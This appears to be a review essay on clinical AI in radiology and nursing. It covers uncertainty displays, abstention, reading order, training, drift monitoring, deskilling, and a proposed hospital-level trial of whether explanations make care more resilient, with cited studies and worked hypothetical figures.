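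The clinical evidence on uncertainty displays is hard to interpret. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed the outlines an AI had drawn on MRI scans. With an uncertainty display, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. But these averages combine good and bad outlines, and a display that wrongly reassured physicians would also make them faster and more trusting. In Rezaeian and colleagues' breast ultrasound experiment, high confidence scores led clinicians to rely too much on the AI.

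Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, try to show where the uncertainty comes from. Their software compresses a patient's data and then rebuilds it, assuming that it will rebuild unfamiliar patients' data badly. It multiplies the error in each rebuilt measurement by that measurement's importance to the prediction. In one case, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that a yes or no was insufficient and that doctors would need to know how much he smoked, which the clinician can ask him.

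In a user study, these breakdowns raised medical experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, compared with uncertainty scores alone. On colorectal cancer data, however, the underlying uncertainty measure separated right from wrong predictions no better than entropy, a simple figure that developers can compute from the model's own probabilities (both had an AUC of 0.81).

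### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can also abstain, which means withholding a doubtful prediction and leaving the case to the clinician. Commercial tools rarely seem to do this, at least in the experience of a radiologist quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, who said that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

In the hypothetical hospital, the AI gets 900 of 1,000 scans right, and radiologists decide correctly on 95% of the scans it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Suppose the AI withholds its 200 least confident predictions, 60 of which are wrong. The remaining 800 predictions are 95% accurate, compared with 90% for all 1,000. Suppose also that radiologists read the other 200 scans without advice and decide correctly on 90% of the 140 the AI would have got right and 80% of the 60 it would have got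 wrong.

| Scans | Number | Correct decisions if the AI always advises | Correct decisions if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 760 | 722 | 722 |
| Confident and wrong | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Doubtful and right | 140 | 133 | 126 |
| Doubtful and wrong | 60 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 | 920 |

Withholding 60 wrong predictions prevents only 12 wrong decisions, because the radiologists would have caught most of the other errors anyway or made the same mistakes without the AI. Abstention also withholds 140 correct predictions, which causes 7 new wrong decisions. Overall, there are 5 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 scans, but radiologists must read 200 of those scans without help. Scans with uncertain predictions also tend to be difficult for people. If the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the 140 scans with correct predictions were below about 86%, abstention would cause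 more wrong decisions than it prevented.

Abstention depends on the AI's confidence, so it can fail in the same conditions as an uncertainty display. Suppose a new X-ray machine reduces the AI's accuracy to 60%, and the software still withholds only 200 of 1,000 predictions, 120 of them wrong. Then 280 of the 800 displayed predictions are wrong, even though the software was supposed to filter out doubtful ones.

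*Just how sure are you?* (2026) suggests abstention for language models that answer questions about medical images. The model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the software withholds answers rated below a threshold, such as 6. The model generates this rating as text, just as it does the answer, so developers have to check it against outcomes like any other probability.

Another danger is that clinicians may assume a scan is clear when the AI flags nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten British breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms twice, six weeks apart, with help from a commercial AI only the second time. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about 10 cancers) to 39% (between 5 and 6). Having already seen the mammograms should have made the second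 reading easier.

For the 14 healthy women the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, with suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region on their own, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, just as the absence of a mark seems to have reassured them about the missed cancers. A tool that abstains should therefore display "no assessment" in a way that can't be mistaken for "nothing found".

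### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a radiologist records a diagnosis before the AI's answer appears, that answer can't influence their first look at the image. The hospital can also use the record to check later whether the AI led the radiologist to abandon a correct diagnosis.

*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* measured how AI changed the diagnoses of three residents, who read children's X-rays first alone and then with AI. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. They missed 129 fractures alone and 100 with AI. Because every resident read the X-rays alone first, the study doesn't show whether that order is safer than seeing the AI's result first.

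An experiment led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane tested both orders, with radiologists seeing the AI's answer either before or after making their own judgement. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's answer came first, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180 readings). When they judged first, they dropped a correct judgement in favour of the altered advice in 33.9% (61 of 180). The difference is small, and the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second leaves out cases where the radiologist was wrong before seeing the AI's answer, while the first may include such cases.

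Recording a judgement before seeing an AI's output doesn't protect clinicians from its errors if they are free to change their answer. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged patients' throat disease, saw the output of an AI that analyses sound, and judged again. In 102 assessments, the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The clinician switched to the AI's answer in 24 of them. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians' accuracy fell from 38.6% to 29.9% after they saw its output.

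Judging a case before seeing the AI's output also takes longer. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of studies on lung nodules in CT scans, found that reading time fell when radiologists saw the AI's marks from the start and rose when they read the scan first. Reading first raised sensitivity by about 2 percentage points, but only two studies compared the two orders. According to the review, simultaneous reading is much more feasible because radiologists' schedules are full. For example, ten extra seconds on each of 200 X-rays would add about 33 minutes to a day's work.

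*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4, either judging each case first or seeing the AI's response first. Physicians who judged first took 688 seconds per case and those who saw the AI first took 631, which was not a significant difference. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, which was significant. Average scores did not differ significantly, at 82% for judging first and 85% for seeing the AI first. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so the physicians had little wrong advice to resist, and the trial is better evidence about time than about catching errors.

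Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem specific to language models. When physicians judged first, they pasted their own answer into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering that answer, but the transcripts suggested it did not. If the AI repeats a physician's mistake, its response looks like a second opinion confirming the mistake. Developers can avoid this by running the model on the case alone and showing its answer later.

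The evidence for this measure is therefore weaker than its popularity suggests. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians seemed to defer more to the AI when its answer came first, but the groups were very small.

### Experience and training

The best-known evidence on who follows wrong advice comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

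| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. The AI was also imaginary, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the ten correct suggestions served to establish its credibility with the radiologists.

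Later studies with other tasks found smaller effects. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. When wrong advice came first in Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%.

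Experience may protect clinicians better against false alarms than against missed disease. The aneurysm experts ignored false findings, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were much less likely than beginners to follow a suggestion that was too high. But the veteran screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study missed far more cancers when the AI failed to mark them. An expert can examine and reject a false mark, but has no prompt to look where the AI marks nothing. The studies differ too much to establish this pattern, but if it holds, it would be a good reason to build training around the cases a tool misses.

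Such training should be specific. Suppose a pneumonia detector is wrong on 30 of 100 bedside X-rays and on 70 of 900 others. A radiologist who knows only that it is 90% accurate has no reason to treat bedside X-rays differently, although the error rate is 30% for them and about 8% for the others. These rates describe the model as a whole, but a radiologist can use them to identify which patients' X-rays to read more slowly. The hospital could then show radiologists twenty of the tool's mistakes on bedside X-rays, with the correct diagnoses. It would have to repeat the exercise whenever an update changed the pattern of errors.

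Experts recommend this kind of teaching far more confidently than the evidence justifies. Pesapane's team calls for training on common AI failures and for lessons based on cases where radiologists and AI disagreed. Dratsch, in an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), suggested teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. None of these proposals is accompanied by a trial comparing how trained and untrained clinicians respond to the same wrong advice. A general warning is probably not enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

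### Evidence for and against competing diagnoses

Another proposal is to change what the AI's advice contains. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, object that most decision support gives doctors a ready-made conclusion, then an explanation to justify it. This can encourage premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis without considering all the evidence. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that a useful explanation should help clinicians distinguish between alternatives, show which evidence supports or weakens each one, and show what information is missing.

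For the patient with a cough and a fever, such a display might look like this:

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Fever; white patch in the right lung | Normal white cell count | Sputum culture |
| Heart failure | Enlarged heart; fluid at both lung bases | No swelling of the legs | Earlier X-ray for comparison |

The radiologist can check every entry, and one wrong entry doesn't settle the diagnosis. If the model mistakes overlapping vessels for a white patch, the radiologist still sees the enlarged heart and the reasons to consider heart failure, whereas a heat map for pneumonia would highlight only the patch.

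Nobody has shown that this helps clinicians catch errors. Sokol and colleagues and Greengrass offer arguments and designs but no trials. The closest test is a trial of Everett and colleagues' system, which compared the physician's assessment with the AI's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both. Physicians who assessed the case first raised their scores from 75% to 82% after using the system, but no group received GPT-4's answer without the comparison. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did badly with lists of five possible diagnoses, which suggests that adding alternatives isn't enough, although a ranked list still points to one answer. A longer table also takes time to read, and a language model that fills it in can invent a finding on either side.

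### Combining these measures with explanations

Most of these measures can work alongside explanations because they act at different moments. Training happens before the clinician opens the scan. The clinician makes a first judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and can see a heat map afterwards. Abstention withholds some predictions but doesn't change the explanations of the others.

Pesapane's experiment is the most direct comparison so far because it varied both the order of work and the display. The table shows the share of altered cases in which radiologists followed the wrong advice.

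| Order | AI's recommendation alone | With Grad-CAM heat map |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Radiologist first | 33.9% | 17.2% |

On these figures, heat maps halved the errors and the order made almost no difference. Heat maps did much better here than in the other reader studies, but there are reasons for caution. The six radiologists always saw the heat maps in the last of three phases, after reading the same mammograms twice, although at least a month passed between phases. Statistical adjustment also weakened the effect, from an odds ratio of 0.38 in the raw AI-first counts to 0.56.

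It matters more that the researchers created the errors by changing the AI's recommendation after the model had produced it. If the heat maps still reflected the original output, they would have clashed with the altered advice and given the radiologists a clue. When a model makes a real mistake, its heat map usually matches the wrong output. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, where the models were actually biased, heat maps did not clearly help clinicians.

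Uncertainty estimates and explanations are harder to combine because clinicians have only a few seconds to read both. Wang and colleagues' user study suggests that a breakdown of the uncertainty adds something to the score alone, but the study measured confidence, and the clinicians in Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment did not clearly benefit from more detailed displays. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study of chest X-ray software, participants wanted information that suited the task without cluttering the screen or disrupting their own reading of the image.

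One way to save space is to show an explanation only when the clinician's first judgement differs from the AI's. In the throat disease study, the two differed in 429 of 800 assessments, so the saving would be modest for a task that hard. But clinicians needed help with those cases. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% of the time if it was wrong, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

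## Do explanations make the whole clinical system more resilient?

The reader studies measured single decisions, usually by a clinician who could not phone a colleague, re-examine the patient or report a fault. Hospital staff can do all three. An explanation that rarely changes a radiologist's mind might still help the hospital notice that its AI is failing, or it might delay that discovery by reassuring staff.

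### The closest direct test

The study that comes closest to testing whether explanations make the whole clinical system more resilient is about nursing. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge ten past intensive care patients. Every case included a chart of vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw an AI's percentage risk of an emergency, annotations marking relevant data on the chart, both, or neither.

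Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10, and performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. The researchers' own article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar effect to predictions, but a weaker one.

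A decline of more than 100% is possible if participants start rating emergencies lower than other patients. For example, people without AI might rate emergencies 4 points higher on average than other patients. If misleading predictions lead them to rate emergencies 0.4 points lower, the difference falls by 110%. Morey and colleagues report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

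The losses were larger than the gains. If every prediction were either extremely good or extremely bad, 59% to 69% would have to be good for the AI to do no net harm. The algorithm also performed poorly on cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so nurses should have been well placed to catch these errors.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that performance collapsed even when the annotations didn't support the prediction. Rayo blames the display, which showed the prediction as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else. Participants might have given the annotations more weight if the prediction had been less prominent. But annotations alone also misled participants when the AI was poor, so the red bar can't be the only cause. The annotations marked data relevant to the patient's condition, which may not be the data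 behind the prediction. The study, like Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment with arrows, is therefore better evidence about the effects of pointing at evidence than about the effects of explaining a model.

The researchers call their method joint activity testing, which Morey and Rayo describe in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* as measuring how well people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. In the nursing study, the challenge increased as the AI became more misleading. A system is brittle if its performance collapses when the challenge is high. The invented figures below show clinicians' accuracy with two displays.

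| Display | AI right | AI slightly wrong | AI badly wrong | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| B | 82% | 79% | 73% | 78% |

If 80% of cases fall in the first column, 15% in the second and 5% in the third, display A scores 91% and display B 81%. A hospital choosing by overall accuracy would pick A, the brittle display. Morey and Rayo also hope to extrapolate from such results to untested situations. This works only if performance keeps following the same trend, and it may not if a new disease causes a new kind of error.

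The nursing study was a simulation without medical images, and most participants were undergraduates. Only 12 were licensed nurses, too few to show whether experience protects against bad advice. Although 462 people took part, the study had only ten patients, so the results for the most misleading predictions depend on a handful of cases. The study is good evidence that annotations do little to stop a misleading prediction from misleading people. It did not measure recovery, because participants could not go back to a patient an hour later and notice that something was wrong, so it doesn't show how a ward would cope after staff were misled.

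### Responding in time

Of Hollnagel's four abilities, the reader studies come closest to measuring the ability to respond. An explanation could help a clinician override a wrong output, or do so sooner, but the studies provide little evidence that heat maps or written explanations do this reliably.

Clinicians' decisions to override an AI system often depend on information other than its explanation. Scientific American describes an emergency department where an AI system flagged a woman for possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told a nurse named Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs because her kidneys could not remove it. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused.

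An explanation of the alert would probably not have helped. It might have listed a fast pulse and a high temperature, and the alert might even have been right about the sepsis. But the standard response was dangerous in this case, and a list of the model's inputs would not have shown that. Hart also needed the authority to refuse an instruction, which a display can't provide.

Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, lists situations in which a surgeon or pathologist should override an AI: poor input quality, low confidence, missing data, or a conflict with anatomy, guidelines or the patient's goals. A clinician can recognise most of these without a heat map. Pan also recommends returning to standard care when the system fails, which is possible only if staff can still provide it.

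### Monitoring for drift

To track its AI's accuracy, a hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, which in radiology can take weeks or months to arrive. If a tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the hospital needs about 85 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At ten cases a day, collecting them takes nearly nine days, plus the wait for confirmation. Explanations don't require confirmed diagnoses, so they might reveal a problem earlier by showing a change in what the model relies on.

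Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested this idea on records from an emergency department in Southampton. They trained a model on 40,309 visits from before the pandemic to predict which patients would be admitted. They then calculated Shapley values for later visits and converted them into shares:

$$s_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

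If breathing rate has a Shapley value of 0.10, mode of arrival 0.06 and age −0.04, their shares of the total absolute value are 50%, 30% and 20%. A rise in admissions makes all the values larger, so the hospital uses shares to see which inputs have become more important relative to the others.

In March 2020, the shares of breathing rate and mode of arrival rose clearly, while the model's weekly AUC showed no significant drop. Over the whole pandemic period, the AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. Average precision, another common measure, improved because a larger proportion of the patients needed admission. The shares therefore changed before the AUC did, and in a period when average precision was misleading.

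This is weaker evidence for early warning than it looks, because breathing rate also peaked in December 2019, probably due to influenza, when the model was working normally. An alarm sensitive enough to go off in March might also have gone off in December. Duckworth and colleagues see the December peak as a possible early sign of viral illness in the community, which could be useful, but a hospital that retrained its model every flu season would waste a lot of effort. Staff in the department also had simpler signs of change in March, such as a sharp drop in patients walking in. The study looked back at one hospital's records and didn't test whether anyone would have acted on the alarm.

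Another approach explains the model's errors. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. Partway through, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, as a faulty data feed might. The overall error looked normal, but dividing it among the inputs showed that the room label began to make predictions worse when the swap occurred. The same method showed that a record of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had gradually gone from improving predictions to worsening them, because staffing and technology had changed how long its treatment took. The method can locate faults that average performance hides, but only after the true durations are known.

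Both studies used tables of named inputs. For X-rays, a hospital could track the share of each heat map that falls outside the lungs. A rise from 10% to 25% in the week a new machine arrives would be worth investigating. But published monitoring of medical images mostly uses other signals. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes systems that track image representations, predictions and the technical data stored with each scan.

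A drift alarm also doesn't establish that patients are at risk. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal numbers of two chest X-ray classifiers in ways that left every output unchanged. For example, if a model's score is $h_1 + h_2$, adding 1 to $h_1$ and subtracting 1 from $h_2$ leaves the score the same. A monitor that tracked the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the outputs raised none.

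The two monitors raised alarms in 97% and 52% of tests with 30 kinds of altered image, such as blurred or darkened ones. The average shift in the predicted probabilities was the best indicator of how much the probabilities would worsen, but a signal based on the internal numbers ranked first for two other performance measures. Both classifiers fell below the minimum accuracy that Badea and colleagues had set. The team didn't test attributions, which could in principle avoid some false alarms because they depend on the output as well as the image.

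It is still reasonable to argue for monitoring something other than performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that performance was a poor guide to whether the X-rays had changed when COVID-19 appeared, and that drift detection depended heavily on the number of images. Amazon and Google already offer attribution monitoring on their commercial platforms. But according to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), it is unclear when such monitoring reliably indicates a drop in performance, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats this as an open problem.

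*FMMO* (2026) proposes combining estimated performance with the stability of explanations and raising an alert if any of its methods finds a problem. This should catch more drift, but it also adds false alarms. If three independent monitors each give a false alarm in 5% of weeks, at least one will do so in 14% of weeks, or about seven weeks a year instead of the two or three expected from a single monitor.

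Hospitals can also monitor the AI more simply by tracking how often radiologists override it, and explanations could affect that rate. In the hypothetical hospital with a 90% accurate AI, radiologists override 105 of 1,000 outputs without heat maps and 59 with them. After the new X-ray machine cuts the AI's accuracy to 60%, they override 270 without heat maps and 206 with them. Heat maps make overrides rarer, but overrides rise about 3.5-fold with them and only 2.6-fold without, because radiologists with heat maps reject fewer correct outputs. So more agreement with the AI doesn't necessarily hide a failure, although it would if the heat maps persuaded radiologists to accept nearly every wrong output.

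### Anticipating failures

Before using an AI tool on patients, a hospital wants to know where it will fail. Explanations have helped most with this in audits, by suggesting cues the tool might be relying on, which researchers could then test. A hospital could run the same kind of audit on its own archive and warn radiologists about the patients for whom the tool is likely to fail.

Rayo and colleagues argue that a machine should first of all show how it is misaligned with the world, even when it has no information indicating a misalignment. A confidence score can't do this when the model is confidently wrong, but a faithful heat map sometimes can, for example by showing that the model relied on a hospital marker in the image. This is perhaps the best argument that explanations make the clinical system more resilient, although it depends on a person recognising what the map means. Clinicians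 in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment often failed to do so.

Seeing heat maps often might also teach radiologists which cases the tool tends to get wrong. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of radiologists the same 50 AI outputs, one group with maps and one without, and then asking both to predict whether the AI will be right about each of 50 new patients. Reader studies have mostly measured whether clinicians follow advice they have already seen, so they don't show whether explanations help clinicians predict when the AI will be wrong. In the nursing study, participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong.

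Developers can't anticipate every failure, whatever tools they use. Morey and colleagues warn that no test before deployment covers every situation and that a patch can introduce new faults. An audit that leads developers to remove one of a model's shortcuts doesn't prepare staff for the next one.

### Learning from incidents

After a missed pneumonia, an investigator wants to know why the model erred and why the radiologist agreed with it. A stored heat map could help answer both questions, but it is more reliable for the second because it shows what was on the radiologist's screen, even if it misrepresents how the model reached its output.

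The hospital has to save the map when the software displays it. If the vendor later updates the model, a recalculated map will describe a different model, and some methods, such as LIME, can give a different result on every run. Saving a 7-by-7 Grad-CAM map takes little storage because it has only 49 numbers. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance system for clinical AI, links each safety report to tamper-proof digital fingerprints and software versions instead of the patient's story, so an investigator can confirm which version was running without circulating private details.

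*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a setting where staff could use such records, modelled on the morbidity and mortality conferences in which hospital doctors have long discussed cases that went badly. Staff would review harms and near misses involving AI without assigning blame, including cases where the AI's contribution is plausible but uncertain. If those cases were excluded, staff might report only obvious software faults and leave out cases in which a doctor followed an AI error that looked reasonable.

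An investigator also needs correct cases for comparison. Without them, an investigator who sees that the heat map highlights a marker in 30 of 40 missed pneumonias might wrongly blame the marker, even if the heat map also highlights it in three quarters of the correctly diagnosed cases. A hospital that stores explanations only when someone reports an incident can't make this comparison.

Keeping explanations to make hospitals more resilient is still a proposal. In audits of chest X-ray and skin models, researchers used explanations to trace errors to a cue, but these were research projects with time and access to the models. There is no comparable evidence that hospitals that keep explanations resolve incidents faster or have fewer repeat incidents.

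### How explanations could reduce resilience

An explanation can make clinicians trust a wrong prediction. In a simulation with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, participants trusted an AI's chest X-ray diagnosis more quickly when it came with an explanation specific to that image, whether or not the diagnosis was right, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*. RSNA (2024) described the danger as relying too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray. Quick trust saves time when the tool works, but it also leaves radiologists less time to notice a mistake.

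Explanations also add work, and they may add the most when staff have the least time for it. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Radiology*, warn of unintended cognitive burdens when radiologists interact with AI results. If a radiologist spends two minutes on each strange-looking heat map and sees ten a day, the maps take 20 minutes. If a new machine raises the number to 60, they take two hours, on top of the extra work caused by wrong predictions. The radiologist will probably start to ignore the maps just when they contain useful information.

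Explanations may also shift responsibility onto clinicians. Once the software displays its supposed reasons, a manager or a court may assume that the clinician could have checked them, although a radiologist can't judge by eye whether a heat map is faithful. In a study of AI decision support in radiology, Naicker et al. (2026) found that medicolegal uncertainty, inconsistent performance and weak communication were among the barriers to trust and adoption. Blaming the radiologist also makes the hospital worse at learning from errors, because if a review concludes that the radiologist should have noticed the odd heat map, nobody may look for the fault in the software.

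### Loss of skill

A hospital can fall back on its clinicians only if they can still do the work without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to detect polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

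This result is worrying, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as different patients or a heavier workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp, a habit that might disappear sooner than a loss of skill.

The study didn't compare AI with and without explanations, and no one has shown that explanations strengthen or weaken the effect. A display that names the features of a suspicious polyp might teach doctors what to look for, while one that marks its exact position might spare them the searching that keeps them in practice. Testing this would require two groups of doctors to use the same AI for months, only one of them with explanations, and then both to work without the AI.

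### What a hospital should monitor

Savage, Sulam and colleagues (2026) set out a framework in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Medical Imaging* that divides the work of maintaining explanations. They require an explanation to be technically robust, suited to its users and matched to the clinical task. For example, a surgeon planning a biopsy needs a location. A child's bone age isn't estimated from a single abnormality, so example images might explain that estimate better.

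Under the framework, developers build ways to collect user feedback. Vendors organise the data and help adapt the explanations to users' preferences. Hospitals lead local implementation, validate the explanations on site, gather feedback and monitor the results. They also have to recheck reliability whenever the explanations change, even when their own radiologists' feedback prompted the change.

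That last duty matters because explanations could get worse when they are adapted to users' preferences. If radiologists prefer maps that mark the lungs, the software may learn to produce such maps even for a model that relies on a hospital marker. Users would be more satisfied, but the explanations would be more plausible and less faithful to the model. After every adjustment, a hospital should therefore repeat a test such as deleting the highlighted pixels. Clinicians' results alone may not reveal a useless map. Savage and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists did no worse with heat maps from a sham aneurysm detector that found almost nothing than with those from a good one.

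The framework mostly covers the quality of explanations, but a resilient hospital has to monitor more than that. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) places surveillance last in a sequence that starts with testing the AI on the hospital's own data, moves to limited and then full deployment, and includes an assessment of the tool's value. *ClinGuard* argues that much of the guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI presupposes a surveillance system that measures how the AI behaves in use, detects drift and bias, records safety events and triggers action. Triggering action is easy to neglect, but an alarm about drifting attributions achieves little unless a named person has the authority to switch the tool off.

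### A trial that could answer the question

None of these studies randomised hospitals to AI with or without explanations and then followed them through a failure. Such a trial is feasible. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) is the protocol for a trial of an early warning system that randomised groups of care settings instead of individual patients. Randomising whole hospitals makes sense here because colleagues talk to each other, and because they detect and repair failures together as an organisation.

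All hospitals in the trial would use the same AI. Half would show clinicians its predictions with explanations, and the other half would show only the predictions. Within each half, researchers could also randomise whether the monitoring team receives alarms based on attribution patterns. This would separate the effect of explanations on clinicians from their effect on monitoring, since explanations might not help radiologists but still help the team that monitors the software.

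Some failures would occur naturally, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner or an outbreak changes its mix of patients. There might be too few of these, so researchers would also plan some. They could insert archived X-rays with known diagnoses into the worklist and run them through a version of the model with a known weakness, such as poor performance on bedside X-rays. The model itself has to make the mistakes, because the heat map may reveal an error that researchers invented, as it may have done in Pesapane's experiment. Using archived cases would put no current patient at risk from the planned errors, but it would take up limited staff time, so an independent committee should be able to stop the exercise if it delays real work.

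The main outcomes would be the time until someone reports the failure and the time until normal performance returns. Researchers can combine these with the number of errors in between:

$$E = N\,(A_0 - A_1)\,(T_d + T_r)$$

Here $N$ is the number of X-rays a day, $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the accuracy of clinicians and AI together before and during the failure, and $T_d$ and $T_r$ are the days needed to detect and repair it. In the hypothetical hospital, which reads 200 X-rays a day, the new machine lowers accuracy by 10.5 points without heat maps and 14.7 points with them. If the hospital takes 20 days to notice the failure without maps and 12 with them, and another 5 to repair it, the failure causes 525 extra errors without maps and 500 with them. Detecting the failure eight days earlier would barely make up for the higher daily error count, so a trial that measured only detection time could reach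 the wrong conclusion.

Each hospital provides only one detection time per failure, however many X-rays it reads. If detection times have a standard deviation of 10 days across hospitals, a trial would need about 25 hospitals with explanations and 25 without to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 8 days. Testing several planned failures at each hospital would somewhat reduce the number of hospitals needed.

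Patient harm is harder to measure because it is rarer. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.8% of patients harmed, the trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group, and more to allow for similarities between patients at the same hospital. Archived X-rays can't provide evidence about harm, so all of it would have to come from natural failures and everyday errors. The researchers would probably have to treat harm as a secondary outcome and review serious cases individually.

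Researchers should test clinicians without AI at the start and end of a trial to find out whether explanations affect the loss of skill. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method that measures a team before, during and after a disruption, but cautions that measures of resilience still need validation. A small pilot could check whether two observers agree on when a hospital detected a failure. Without a clear definition, one hospital might date detection to the first radiologist's complaint and another to the day its managers switched the tool off. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, the SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI reporting standards for AI trials emphasise software versions, human-AI interaction and shifts in the data. The version matters particularly in a long trial, because an update halfway through could fix the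 weakness the researchers had planned to use.
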